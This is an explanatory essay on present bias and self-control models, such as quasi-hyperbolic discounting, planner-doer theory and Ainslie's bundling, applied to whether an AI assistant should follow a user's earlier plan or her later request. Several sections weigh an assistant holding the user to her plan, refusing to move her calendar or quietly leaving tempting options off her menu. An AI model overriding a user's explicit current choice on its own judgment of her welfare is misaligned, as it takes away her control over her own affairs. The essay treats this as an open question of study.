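# Planner or momentary chooser: which self should an AI assistant serve when its user is present-biased?

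## The question, and what present bias is

Present bias is the extra weight people give to whatever happens now, beyond any ordinary preference for having good things sooner. It leads them to reverse their own plans. Economists have used it to explain why people save too little and put off unpleasant work. It also matters for the design of AI assistants, which take instructions from the same person at different times.

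Suppose that on Sunday a user tells her assistant to make sure she writes a work report the following Saturday. The assistant blocks out the day. On Saturday morning she asks it to move the report to next week because she would like to see a film. Nothing unexpected happened during the week. Both instructions are sincere, but the assistant can carry out only one of them.

The Sunday user is the planner, who judges her options when none of them is immediate, and the Saturday user is the same person as momentary chooser, when one of them is. Some economists treat the two as separate agents within one person, a planner and a doer.

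*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) asks whether an AI should cater to its user's immediate preferences or challenge them for the sake of long-term benefit. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a guide for scoring models' answers when a user asks for advice on choosing between something pleasant now and something clearly better later. A clear recommendation of the long-term option scores 0, "fully aligned", and an enthusiastic recommendation of the short-term one scores 100, fully misaligned. This scoring favours the planner, but the case is easier than the one this report considers, because a user who asks for advice has not yet given an order.

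### Discounting

Discounting means giving a later pleasure or pain less weight than the same pleasure or pain now. Economists express this weight as a number that multiplies utility, their word for how good or bad an experience is for the person who has it. In these models, people discount experiences rather than payments, since someone with money in the bank has little reason to care whether her salary arrives on Friday or Monday.

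In the standard model, exponential discounting, each period of delay multiplies the weight on an experience by the same discount factor, δ (delta). If δ is 0.9 per week, an experience one week away counts for 0.9 of its value and one two weeks away for 0.81. As Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out, the model condenses all the different motives people have about time into a single discount rate. It also keeps a person's preferences consistent over time, which matters here. The weight on any week is δ times the weight on the week before, whether both are a year off or the earlier one is today, so a person who ranks two options one way in advance ranks them the same way when the time comes.

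Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked what happens without that property. Suppose a person chooses the plan that looks best to her today and is free to reconsider later. Strotz concluded that in general she will not follow it, even if all her expectations turn out to be right. The weight I put on drinking champagne next September 26 may depend on the fact that it is my birthday, or on how far away it is. If it depends on how far away the date is, the weight can change as the date approaches. Strotz proved that in this case a person is sure to follow her plan only if her discount rate is constant, which is the exponential case.

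Psychologists working with animals in the 1960s and 1970s proposed a different curve. In hyperbolic discounting, the weight on something k periods away is 1/(1 + hk), where h sets how steeply the person discounts. The curve drops quickly at first and then flattens. For example, a person with h = 1 per week might choose between a reward of 10 and a reward of 15 that comes one week later. If the smaller reward is available now, she values it at 10 and the larger at 7.5, so she takes the smaller. If both are four weeks further away, she values them at 2 and 2.5, so she prefers to wait for the larger. With exponential discounting, the added delay would shrink both values in the same proportion, so it could never reverse her preference.

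Economists mostly use a simpler version, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which puts the whole of the distortion at the line between now and later:

U = u(now) + β × [δ × u(1 period later) + δ² × u(2 periods later) + δ³ × u(3 periods later) + …]

or, more compactly, U = u(now) + β × the sum of δᵏ × u(k periods later), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. U is the total value of a course of action as the person sees it at this moment. Each u is the utility she experiences in one period, and k counts how many periods away it is. The discount factor δ captures ordinary patience or impatience. β (beta) is the present-bias factor. It multiplies everything later than now, once, however much later it is. If β is 1, the formula is plain exponential discounting. If β is below 1, the present gets a bonus.

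Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, applied the formula to successive generations, with u(now) standing for the welfare of the people alive today. In the 1990s David Laibson applied it to successive moments in one person's life, and it became the field's standard model, largely because it was convenient, as its users admit. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, argue that it also fits the psychology better than the hyperbola does, because nearly all of the inconsistency is in how people weigh now against later, though they concede that little evidence compares the two curves directly.

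Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, show how the formula makes a plan reverse. Let an activity have a cost c at the time of doing it and a benefit b afterwards, and set δ to 1 to exclude ordinary impatience. For someone deciding now, the activity is worth −c + βb. For someone deciding in advance, both cost and benefit lie in the future, so β multiplies both and the activity is worth β(b − c). Whenever b is larger than c but βb is smaller than c, the person wants to do the activity later but not now. Suppose the report has a cost of 6 in lost leisure and a benefit of 10 at work, with β at 1/2. On Sunday, the Saturday session is worth ½ × (10 − 6) = 2. On Saturday, it is worth 5 − 6 = −1, because the lost leisure is now immediate and β no longer discounts it.

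### Four Saturdays

How much harm present bias does depends on whether the person foresees it. A naive person believes her future selves will want to do what she now wants them to do. A sophisticated person knows exactly how biased she will be. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) separates the effects of naivety and sophistication with an example very close to the user's report.

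A person must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays, and doing so means missing that day's film. The first film is mediocre, the second is good, the third is great, and the fourth is one she has been longing to see. By missing them she would give up 3, 5, 8 and 13 units of enjoyment, respectively. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever week she writes it, so her choice depends only on the enjoyment she gives up. β is 1/2 and δ is 1. She cannot commit in advance, so each Saturday she decides only whether to write the report that day. If she hasn't written it by the last Saturday, she has to write it then.

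An unbiased person works on the first Saturday, at a cost of 3. The biased person plans to do the same on the Sunday before, because all four costs are still in the future and β halves each of them. On Saturday, β no longer halves the cost of working that day.

| Saturday | Cost of working today | How the later Saturdays look today | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5, 4, 6.5 | Waits, expecting to work in week 2 | Waits, knowing she will work in week 2 |
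| 2 | 5 | 4, 6.5 | Waits, expecting to work in week 3 | Works |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | Waits, expecting to work in week 4 | (would wait) |
| 4 | 13 | none left | Works | (would have to work) |

The naive person makes the same mistake three times. Each week, working next Saturday looks like a slightly smaller loss than working this Saturday (2.5 against 3, then 4 against 5, then 6.5 against 8), and she assumes that she will go through with it. She ends up working on the fourth Saturday, when the loss is 13.

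The sophisticated person has the same preferences but reasons backwards from the end, a method Collins describes in *Sophisticated present bias*. In week 3 she would put the work off, because doing it then would cost 8 and waiting would feel like 6.5. So in week 2, waiting really means working in week 4, which feels like 6.5, and she will work in week 2 instead, at a cost of 5. Knowing that, she can safely take the first Saturday off, since a cost of 5 next week feels like 2.5 today and working now would cost 3.

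Suppose a naive user has an assistant. If it always obeys her current request, it moves the report three times and she loses 13. If it can't change her calendar but truthfully forecasts what she will do, and she believes it, she learns on the second Saturday that if she postpones again, she will end up doing the report in week 4. She works that day and loses 5. If the assistant holds her to Sunday's plan, she works on the first Saturday and loses 3.

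The forecast alone accounts for 8 of the 10 points saved. This user loses 2 points because of the bias itself and the other 8 because she doesn't know she has it. Obeying her on that first Saturday also serves her badly by her own standards that day. She asks for a delay because she thinks she will lose 2.5 points by waiting, compared with 3 by working at once. Her actual loss from the delay is 6.5, even after she halves it.

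Honest forecasting can leave a present-biased person worse off. O'Donoghue and Rabin show this in a second version of the example, in which the pleasure is immediate. The person has a coupon for one film in the same four weeks, and the values 3, 5, 8 and 13 now measure enjoyment, so waiting for the last film is best. The naive person holds out until week 3 because she believes she will wait for the best film, then gives in and sees the great one, worth 8. The sophisticated person knows that she would give in during week 3, so waiting in week 2 no longer seems worthwhile to her, and then neither does waiting in week 1. She uses her coupon on the mediocre film, worth 3. A truthful forecast would have left the naive user 5 points worse off by removing the false belief that kept her waiting until week 3. An assistant that held her to the plan would have got her the full 13.

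Holding the user to her plan scores best in both versions, largely because the totals weigh all four weeks equally, as the planner does. Judging welfare this way, as if β were 1, is called the long-run criterion, and it needs its own defence. In *Who Are I*, He and Zhou (2021) revisit three types of person that Strotz described: one who never notices the inconsistency, one who commits to the original plan, and one who cannot commit and plans around her own future disobedience. These types correspond closely to the users of the three assistants. He and Zhou doubt that ranking them is even meaningful, because there is no common standard for comparing them.

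### Three positions

One answer to the user's Saturday request is that the assistant should serve the long-run planner and do what she would want from a distance, even if she never spelled it out. Another is that it should serve the person asking now, who may hear a forecast or a warning but makes the final decision. A third is that it should enforce only the limits the user set in advance. In the case of the report, serving the planner and enforcing limits lead to the same action, because the user stated her plan on Sunday. They differ when she said nothing on Sunday and the assistant has to guess what she would want.

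This assumes that Saturday's request comes from present bias, but it might come from plain impatience. Suppose a user has no present bias (β = 1), each week of delay halves the weight she gives a cost (δ = 1/2), and the reward for the report arrives on a fixed date after the fourth Saturday. From the first Saturday, the four costs count as 3, 2.5, 2 and about 1.6, so she too writes the report in week 4 and misses the best film. But on Sunday she would also have chosen week 4, so she never contradicts herself and the assistant has no conflict to settle.

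But impatience that strong is hard to believe in as a general trait. In a 2015 article, O'Donoghue and Rabin consider someone who cares just 1 percent less about each day than about the day before it. Over a year the weight falls to 0.99 to the power 365, or 0.026, so this person would care roughly 40 times as much about today as about the same day next year. Nobody is that impatient, so O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that any noticeable impatience over a day or a week is a sign of present bias.

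The request might also come from something the user has learned since Sunday. Ericson and Laibson's definition of consistency allows for this. A person is consistent if she sticks to what she earlier wanted for the circumstances that have arisen. Someone who planned to exercise and then twisted an ankle has not reversed a preference by staying at home. Ericson and Laibson also call the general pattern "present-focused preferences" rather than "present bias", because "bias" already implies a mistake.

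When people change their choices, it is very hard to rule out new information as the reason. In a well-known experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50 percent of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead, and about 20 percent did when they could revise the choice on the day. Present bias could explain the drop, but Strack and Taubinsky, in a 2021 working paper, reproduced the same figures with imaginary people who have no present bias. On the day, each of them has a 20 percent chance of feeling stuffed, in which case the healthy snack is better by 5 points; otherwise the unhealthy one is better by 1. People who don't yet know how they will feel should order the healthy snack, since 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38 percent of people don't know in advance and the rest do, half the group orders the healthy snack, a fifth eats it, and every switch is towards the unhealthy one.

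Real choices seem to be partly like this. Casari and Dragone (2015) recorded people's plans in an experiment and followed them over several dates. They found that reversals were widespread and that people wanted flexibility. Neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting could explain this pattern.

In the published version of *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) prove that, for a broad class of preferences, changed choices show that a person is time-inconsistent only if their later ranking of two options is always the opposite of their earlier one. One postponed Saturday is far from meeting that condition. An assistant that saw only Sunday's instruction and Saturday's could not tell whether the user was present-biased or had woken up with a headache.

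## Three models of a person divided over time

An assistant that knows its user is present-biased must still decide how much authority Sunday's instruction has over Saturday's. That depends partly on how the user's Sunday self and Saturday self are related. Some economists describe them as a manager and an employee. The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes them as equals who have to bargain with each other. Another economic model treats the user as a single person who finds it tiring to have some options available.

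### A planner and her doers

Thaler and Shefrin (1977), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, added the means of self-control that Strotz's account of inconsistent plans lacked. They borrowed a problem from the economics of organisations: a firm's owner wants it to prosper for years, while an employee may mainly want an easy day, so the owner has to find ways to get the employee to act in the firm's interest. They put the same problem inside one person. The planner cares about her whole life. The doers each live for one period, care only about enjoying it, and make all the actual choices.

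The planner can steer a doer in three ways. She can use willpower, for instance by making the doer feel guilty about every hour spent away from the report. She can change the incentives, for instance by promising a friend $50 if she hasn't finished by Sunday. Or she can impose a rule that removes the choice, as an employee does when she signs up to have pension contributions deducted from her pay before she receives it. Guilt reduces the doer's pleasure, which the planner cares about, so willpower has a drawback for her too. A rule that removes the choice leaves the doer nothing to resist, so it avoids this drawback.

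In an essay for Chicago Booth, Thaler uses the model to explain why his dinner guests were happy when he took away a bowl of cashews they had been eating. The guests' planners wanted to save their appetites for dinner, but their doers kept reaching into the bowl. Standard theory, by contrast, holds that losing an option can't make anyone better off. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) listed the model among the contributions behind Thaler's Nobel prize. Shefrin (2025) counts it as the first formal economic model with two systems inside one decision-maker, a division that Daniel Kahneman later popularised as fast and slow thinking.

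The original model dealt only with saving. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, extended the idea to choices in general and explicitly included the enjoyment lost by exerting self-control. Their long-run and short-run selves agree about what makes any one day pleasant, but each short-run self cares only about its own day. Each day, the long-run self first decides how much self-control to exert, which changes what the short-run self wants but makes the day worse for both. The short-run self then does whatever it now likes best. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the outcome is the same as if a single person maximised her lifetime enjoyment minus the enjoyment lost to self-control.

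In the simplest version, that cost is proportional to the immediate pleasure she gives up. In the report example, suppose a free Saturday gives her 6 units of pleasure, the report brings a later benefit of 10, and she has no ordinary impatience. Let g be the cost of resisting one unit of immediate pleasure. Taking the day off is worth 6, and working is worth 10 − 6g. If g is 1/2, working is worth 7, so she works. If g is 1, working is worth only 4, so the long-run self lets her take the day off. A request to postpone the report may therefore reflect the planner's own decision that resisting wasn't worthwhile this Saturday.

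On Sunday the short-run self doesn't care what happens next Saturday, so the long-run self can get it to commit to restrictions with almost no effort. If those restrictions leave no alternative to the report, the user has no temptation to resist on Saturday, and working is worth the full 10. A user who would have worked anyway gains 3, and one who would have given in gains 4.

In this model, an assistant is a tool the planner can use on Sunday to arrange, with little effort, what would take willpower on Saturday. Fudenberg and Levine describe a bank account that does the same job. If one short-run self withdraws the money and a later one spends it, people save exactly as much as they would if self-control took no effort. But they spend all of a small enough cash windfall. An assistant would work the same way as the bank account if it agreed on a budget with its user before she reached the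 shop.

The tool works only if the doer can't take it over. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, objects that it is unclear what, other than physical restrictions, stops the doer from seizing control in Fudenberg and Levine's model. The same objection applies to an assistant that unblocks the calendar on request, because the free Saturday is then available again and resisting it again takes effort.

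In Fudenberg and Levine's model, the short-run self carries out every action in the outside world, so every message the assistant receives comes from a short-run self. That includes Sunday's message, which expresses the planner's wishes only because its sender had nothing immediate at stake.

The 2006 model also makes timing matter too much. *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) addresses this fault. If a short-run self cares only about the current period, then a decision made one period early involves no temptation, however short the period is. With one-minute periods, an assistant could free its user from temptation by asking about the film at 9:59 instead of 10:00. The problem disappears if the short-run self cares even a little about what comes next. The revised model also includes a mental resource that recent self-control uses up, so resisting is harder after a day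 of resisting other things.

### Bargaining with later selves

Ainslie's model has no planner. It treats a person as a succession of selves, each of which discounts hyperbolically and wants the most reward as seen from its own moment. He writes the discount curve as A/(1 + kD), where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k is the steepness (called h in the earlier example).

Suppose k is 0.2 per day and a person can have 60 now or 100 in four days. The 100 is worth 100/1.8 = 55.6 to her, so she takes the 60. Ten days earlier she would have chosen to wait, because the 100 was then worth 100/3.8 = 26.3 to her and the 60 was worth 60/3 = 20. But suppose she will face the same choice once a week for five weeks and has to make all five choices today.

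| Choice | Value today of taking 60 | Value today of waiting for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| This week | 60 | 55.6 |
| Next week | 25 | 31.2 |
| In two weeks | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| In three weeks | 11.5 | 16.7 |
| In four weeks | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| All five | 121.4 | 138.7 |

Now she waits, because the smaller reward is worth more to her only in the first week, when it is immediate, and the larger one is worth more in the other four. Ainslie calls this grouping of choices bundling. Bundling just two weeks would be enough, since the larger rewards would be worth 86.8 to her and the smaller ones 85.

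Under exponential discounting, bundling would change nothing, because a person who prefers the smaller reward this week prefers it every week. Ainslie argues that bundling helps little more under quasi-hyperbolic discounting. He compares four rewards of 10, spaced ten days apart, on curves that both value the first at 1. The four together are worth 2.15 on the hyperbolic curve and only 1.11 on the quasi-hyperbolic one. But his comparison assumes steep discounting through δ. With β at 1/2 and δ at 1, as in the example of the four Saturdays, the smaller reward of 60 beats the larger reward of 100 in a single choice (60 to 50) but loses in a bundle of five (180 to 250). Ainslie accepts that bundling can work for someone who is already patient about the future, but he replies that people are born impatient, so a model of self-control should explain how they become patient instead of assuming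 it.

People can seldom commit to a whole bundle of choices at once. On Saturday the user can take the day off and resolve to do better from next week, as O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive person does three times in a row. Ainslie argues that people can still link their choices by treating one as a test case. If she gives in today, she learns something about the kind of person she is and expects to give in next week as well.

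The example shows how strong that link has to be. Waiting today leaves her 4.4 worse off. Waiting in all four later weeks, instead of giving in every time, is worth about 21.8 to her today. So waiting now is worthwhile if giving in would lower her chance of keeping to the plan later by more than about 20 percentage points. If she thinks today's choice won't affect the later ones, she should take the 60.

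Ainslie describes the situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both cheat than if both cooperate. When the same parties meet repeatedly, fear of retaliation can keep them cooperating. A person's later self can't retaliate against an earlier one that cheated, because the earlier self is gone, but it can lose confidence. A recovering alcoholic who has a drink tonight gives tomorrow's self less reason to stay sober, because tomorrow's effort now looks likely to be wasted. Ainslie uses the term "personal rules" for the lines a person draws between cooperating and cheating. He compares them to the mental accounts that Thaler and Shefrin described, in which people treat some of their money as off limits although it would buy the same things as the rest.

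He supports this with a thought experiment. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, she may as well smoke. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, she may as well smoke then too, since one cigarette will do little harm. She has a reason to hold out only if her future is still open and today's choice is evidence about it.

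Kirby and Guastello tested bundling on students in 2001. They first used an auction to find the smallest early payment that each student preferred to a larger, later one. One group then chose between the two sums on five occasions, several days apart. A second group made all five choices on the first occasion. A third group chose on each occasion, but the experimenters told them that their current choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. Far more students waited for the larger sum when they made all the choices at once, and the third group fell in between. The pattern was the same when the rewards were slices of pizza. Ainslie also reports that he and John Monterosso found bundling in rats, which chose the larger, later helping of sugar water more often when one choice settled the next three trials, so the effect probably doesn't depend on culture or sophisticated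 reasoning.

Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, corrected a flaw in earlier experiments on people. Bundling five rewards also makes the total larger, and people tend to be more patient about large sums. Stein and Madden kept the totals at $500 and $1,000 and split them into one, three or nine instalments. Among the 252 people in their online sample, the average delay per instalment at which the two options seemed equally good rose from 266 days with one instalment to 443 with three and 715 with nine. The money was hypothetical, but the effect was close to what adding up hyperbolic values predicts.

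These results show that people wait more when one choice settles several outcomes. They are weaker evidence for personal rules, which leave a person free to choose again each time. The closest test of such rules is the suggestion in Kirby and Guastello's experiment, but Stein and Madden note that its effect on choices about money was not statistically significant. A later experiment by Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues found that the same suggestion made smokers, but not non-smokers, more patient about money. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, counted only four bundling experiments, three of them with positive results.

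Some evidence also points the other way. In *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, Khan and Dhar (2007) offered 80 students a free rental of a highbrow or lowbrow film. A lowbrow film was the choice of 57.5 percent of those who thought they were choosing only once, and 80 percent of those who expected to choose again the following week. In a related experiment with magazines, 67 percent of participants predicted that they would pick a highbrow one the following week, but only 36 percent of a comparable group did when the week came. And when Khan and Dhar told people that their snack the next week would be plain yogurt, 90 percent took a cookie this week, compared with 70 percent of those who expected to choose again. The smoker who hears that she will never smoke again is in much the same position as the people who were told they would get yogurt.

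The two sets of results are compatible. Khan and Dhar's participants knew that more choices were coming, but they saw those choices as chances to make up for today's, not as repeats of it. An assistant that only showed its user three more free Saturdays might therefore encourage her to put the report off.

In Ainslie's model, the assistant can help by supplying the record that makes each choice a precedent. It can tell her that she has postponed the report on each of the past three Saturdays, each time meaning to write it the following week. That makes it harder for her to believe that today is an exception. Wang and Monterosso (2025), in *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits*, similarly suggest that people who want to quit smoking or spend less time on social media treat a single choice as a choice of general policy. But an assistant could also do harm, because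 people under temptation look for reasons why today shouldn't count, and helping them find persuasive ones makes the rule easier to break.

The record can also harm the user after a lapse. A recovering alcoholic's first drink often leads to a sudden loss of control, which Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, attributes more to lost confidence than to chemistry. When experimenters gave alcoholic volunteers either alcoholic punch or an indistinguishable placebo, those who believed they had drunk alcohol felt cravings, and the alcohol itself made no difference. Ainslie interprets the advice of Alcoholics Anonymous to stay sober one day at a time as a way to restart the bargaining when trust is low. By the same logic, an assistant whose user had just broken a rule might do better to propose a single Saturday's work than to show her the whole history.

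### One self and a tempting menu

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) begins with the example of a woman choosing where to eat lunch. In the morning, when she isn't hungry, she prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger. She knows she will crave the hamburger at lunchtime, so she picks a vegetarian restaurant. At a restaurant that serves both, she may still order the vegetarian dish, but having to resist the hamburger will leave her worse off.

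Their model therefore assigns a value to whole menus, meaning the sets of options a person will face later. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u(x) is how good option x would be if it were the only thing on the menu, and v(x) is how tempting it is. When the time comes, she chooses the option with the highest u + v, a compromise between what is good for her and what tempts her. The last term subtracts the temptation of the most tempting option on the menu, whether or not she chooses it. So if she chooses x, she ends up with u(x) minus the cost of self-control, which is the difference between the strongest temptation on the menu and the temptation of x.

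In this example, the report has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and the film has a u of 6 and a v of 3. If only the report is available, she gets 10. If both are available, u + v is 10 for the report and 9 for the film, so she works, and the menu is worth 10 − 3 = 7. The film lowers the menu's value by 3 even though she never watches it. If the film's v rises to 6, its u + v is 12, so she watches it and gets 12 − 6 = 6, the same as if the film had been her only option. These totals of 7 and 6 match the ones from Fudenberg and Levine's model when g was 1/2 and 1, because the basic version of that model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms.

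The person in this model wants fewer options, even though her preferences stay the same from Sunday to Saturday and her earlier and later selves don't conflict. Those preferences cover both what she does and what she must turn down to do it. On both days, she would rather the film weren't available. If it is available and its v is 6, watching it gives her 6 and working gives her 4, so even on Sunday she would agree that she should go in that case.

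Gul and Pesendorfer emphasise that if a person consists of conflicting selves, as in Strotz's model, a change is clearly an improvement only if every self gains, and removing an option can never meet that test. In their own model, a person has a single self, who is unambiguously better off without a temptation she would have ruled out in advance. However, Gul and Pesendorfer's *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002) reports that, in finite settings, their model can reproduce all the behaviour that the time-inconsistent models generate. An assistant could therefore see its user give in to temptation every Saturday without being able to tell whether she has one self or several.

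In this model the assistant chooses what goes on the user's menu. Listing a film with a warning still keeps it on the menu, so the assistant would do better to leave it out. The assistant also has to decide early and keep to its decision. If the user can get the film by asking three times, it is still available, and resisting it takes effort until she gives in.

However, removing options one at a time can backfire. Suppose she can write the report, write half of it and see a film (u = 8, v = 5), or waste the whole weekend (u = 0, v = 12). She writes half and sees the film, because that option has the highest u + v, at 13. If the assistant removes that option as too tempting, she wastes the weekend, because its u + v is 12 and the full report's is only 10.

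The formula also depends on a restrictive assumption, which Gul and Pesendorfer call set betweenness. If one menu is at least as good as another, the two combined must be no better than the first and no worse than the second, so only the most tempting option matters. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might add up, or that a person might not know in advance which option will tempt her. Then the combined menu could be worse than either one alone. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the assumption excludes plausible kinds of temptation like these. For example, a user who doesn't know whether she will crave crisps or chocolate has reason to keep both out of the house.

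### Where the models disagree

The planner–doer models give a reason to rank the planner above the doers, since the planner takes every period into account, including Saturday, while Saturday's doer cares only about Saturday. Ainslie doubts that anyone holds the planner's job permanently. A person who wants good relations with her colleagues may have to restrain a wish for revenge on one of them. But revenge can take patience too, and to get it she may have to restrain an urge to shout at him today. Her wish for revenge is the doer in the first conflict and the planner in the second. If Ainslie is right, an assistant can side with a longer-range interest against a shorter-range one, but there may be no final planner for it to serve.

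Brain imaging hasn't settled this. Fudenberg and Levine cite a 2004 study by McClure and colleagues that linked impulsive choices and long-term planning to different areas of the brain. Ainslie cites later work in which all the areas involved in valuing rewards responded to delayed rewards and discounted them at the same rate.

Gul and Pesendorfer's model has only one self, so there are no selves to rank, but its standard still comes from the earlier moment. They infer u from what a person wants when she chooses a menu in advance, and they treat whatever draws her away from that at lunchtime as temptation. An assistant that relied on the model would already be favoring her Sunday preferences over her lunchtime ones.

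The models also disagree about whether resisting temptation in itself makes a person worse off. Fudenberg and Levine assume that it does, as do Gul and Pesendorfer. If they are right, an assistant can help even people who never give in, by removing the temptation. The user who works on Saturday with the film available gets 7. Without the film she would get 10, although her behaviour would look the same. Ainslie objects that effort doesn't track the strength of the temptation in this way. A recovering alcoholic finds it easier to abstain as she grows more confident that she won't lapse. Orthodox Jews who smoke during the week but never on the Sabbath report that abstaining that day takes little effort. Ainslie's explanation is that a firm rule gives people a motive stronger than the temptation, so they have little to resist. His opponents could reply that on the Sabbath a cigarette is, in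 effect, not an available option. Massin and Gauchot (2021) argue in *Resolve is always effortful* that his effortless cases are habits, which people formed through earlier, effortful resolve.

This affects what an assistant should do for a user who already manages to resist temptation. If resisting is a strain, the assistant should remove the temptation. If Ainslie is right, removing it may help her little and could even set her back, because a choice the assistant forces on her isn't evidence of what she would do unaided.

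The third disagreement is about rigid rules. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, locking in the option that looks best in advance never hurts, provided it really is best and nothing changes in the meantime. Ainslie thinks rules can harm people even when they succeed. He lists compulsiveness, rationalisation and denial among the possible results of bargaining with oneself. A rule works because the person fears that one exception will destroy it, and that fear also applies to exceptions that would be good for her.

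His formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the person choosing between 60 now and 100 in four days faces that choice every week for twenty weeks, but in the first week the immediate reward is also 100. Taking it immediately is better however far ahead she considers the choice, since waiting gains her nothing. On the day, the immediate 100 is worth 44.4 more to her than the delayed one. But if she believes that one exception would lead her to give in for the other nineteen weeks, the loss she expects is worth about 55 to her that day. So she keeps to the rule and waits four days for no benefit.

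An assistant could make such exceptions safer. If its record showed that this week's offer was unusual, she could take the 100 without concluding that her rule had failed. But she would have to trust it not to accept a weaker excuse the following week.

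## The case for serving the long-run planner

The usual way to judge a present-biased person's welfare is by the planner's weights. O'Donoghue and Rabin gave this long-run criterion its standard form in 1999. They imagine a date before the first decision, when the person has nothing to choose and weighs all later periods equally. They then ask which course of action she would prefer. An assistant that applied this criterion would resist the request to move the report, even if the user had not stated a plan.

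The criterion doesn't favour work over pleasure. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005) illustrate it in *Optimal taxes for sin goods* with a person deciding whether to buy a bag of crisps. The bag gives her immediate pleasure v, and she later bears its price p and a health cost c. The planner wants her to buy it whenever v is greater than c + p. In the shop, she buys it whenever v is greater than β(c + p). Suppose the price and the health cost add up to 5 and β is 1/2. Planner and chooser then disagree only about bags worth between 2.5 and 5. Both want any bag worth more than that, so an assistant that served the planner would still order crisps fairly often.

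### What the other selves want

The main argument for serving the long-run planner is that people rarely endorse their own present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe it as a preference that people disagree with "at every other moment of their lives". For example, the user wants Saturday free only once Saturday arrives.

Some economists first dealt with this disagreement by giving every self a veto, the strict test that Gul and Pesendorfer describe. By this test, writing the report in week 4, as the naive person does, is worse than writing it in week 1, because every self prefers week 1. But the test can't rank week 1 against week 2. The table shows how large the burden looks to each self, assuming that past burdens no longer matter to her.

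| Self | Report written in week 1 | Report written in week 2 | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday before | 1.5 | 2.5 | Week 1 |
| First Saturday | 3 | 2.5 | Week 2 |
| Second Saturday | 0 | 5 | Week 1 |
| Third and fourth Saturdays | 0 | 0 | Neither |

O'Donoghue and Rabin reject the test because it lets one self, who stands to gain half a unit, veto a change that would save the person 2 units overall. In their 2015 article, they report that the two approaches often lead to the same conclusions. They expect economists to settle on the long-run criterion, though they concede that the field hasn't agreed on a criterion.

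Counting selves is a weak way to defend serving the planner, however. The second Saturday's self prefers week 1 because otherwise she will have to do the work herself, and Sunday's self has nothing immediate to lose. A majority can also be unfair, as when a committee votes that its one dissenter should do all the work. And the count depends on how finely one divides time and on what the later selves think about the past. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, points out that choices can't reveal how a person values what has already happened, because no choice can change it. He considers the usual assumption that she is indifferent to the past arbitrary and probably false.

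A better defence doesn't rely on a vote among the selves. It gives each experience the weight it has for the person while she is living through it. The 6 units of leisure she loses on Saturday then count in full, and so does the report's benefit of 10, because it too will be present when it arrives. The planner makes this same comparison of 10 against 6. Saturday's chooser instead counts the cost in full but halves the benefit because it is still in the future. On this argument, the planner's weights are fair because they treat every self's present alike.

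This defence depends on the benefit being worth 10 when it comes. It might not be under an interpretation Bernheim suggests, in which happiness comes from living in the moment and people over-intellectualise decisions about the future. The quasi-hyperbolic formula can't rule this out, because it describes what people choose without showing which choice is the mistake. A β of 1/2 could mean that on Saturday the user underrates the report's benefit, or that on Sunday she underrated how much a free day would mean to her.

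In some circumstances the momentary chooser would agree with the planner. Maxted (2023), in *Present Bias Unconstrained*, studies saving in a model where each self lives for only an instant. The present then adds almost nothing to the total, so each self values the future at β times what the planner does, and the policy that is best for the planner is also best for every self. The two can also agree when the user must choose one rule for this Saturday and the next. Working is worth −1 to her this Saturday and 2 the next, so always working is worth 1 and never working is worth 0. She therefore chooses to work, as in Ainslie's bundles. She would prefer a rule that starts next week, since it is worth 2, and next week she could ask for the same delay again. This temptation disappears in Maxted's model because an exception that lasts an instant is worth nothing, but it remains here because a free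 Saturday is long enough to have value.

Maxted also uses the criterion to estimate the harm present bias does to savers, expressed as a permanent tax on their consumption. With one standard assumption about attitudes to risk, a person with a β of 0.75 who foresees her bias loses as much as she would from a 2 percent tax. For a fully naive person with a β of 0.5, the figure is 17.2 percent. If these estimates are roughly right, an assistant that always deferred to the momentary chooser could leave some users much worse off by the planner's standard.

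### A preference about the calendar

The second argument is that present bias changes what people prefer even when the options stay the same. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They say that virtually everyone asked on February 1 would choose the seven hours, but that on April 1 most people would be inclined to wait and do the eight. The work hasn't become any harder. Reasons for wanting something usually refer to what it is like, but the only thing that has changed here is that April 1 is now "today", which every day becomes in turn.

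George Akerlof (1991, cited in O'Donoghue and Rabin) treats present bias as a kind of illusion, in which the immediate downsides of a choice look larger than they are by the person's true preferences. An assistant that corrected the illusion would work much like a map that shows a walker that the nearer hill isn't the higher one.

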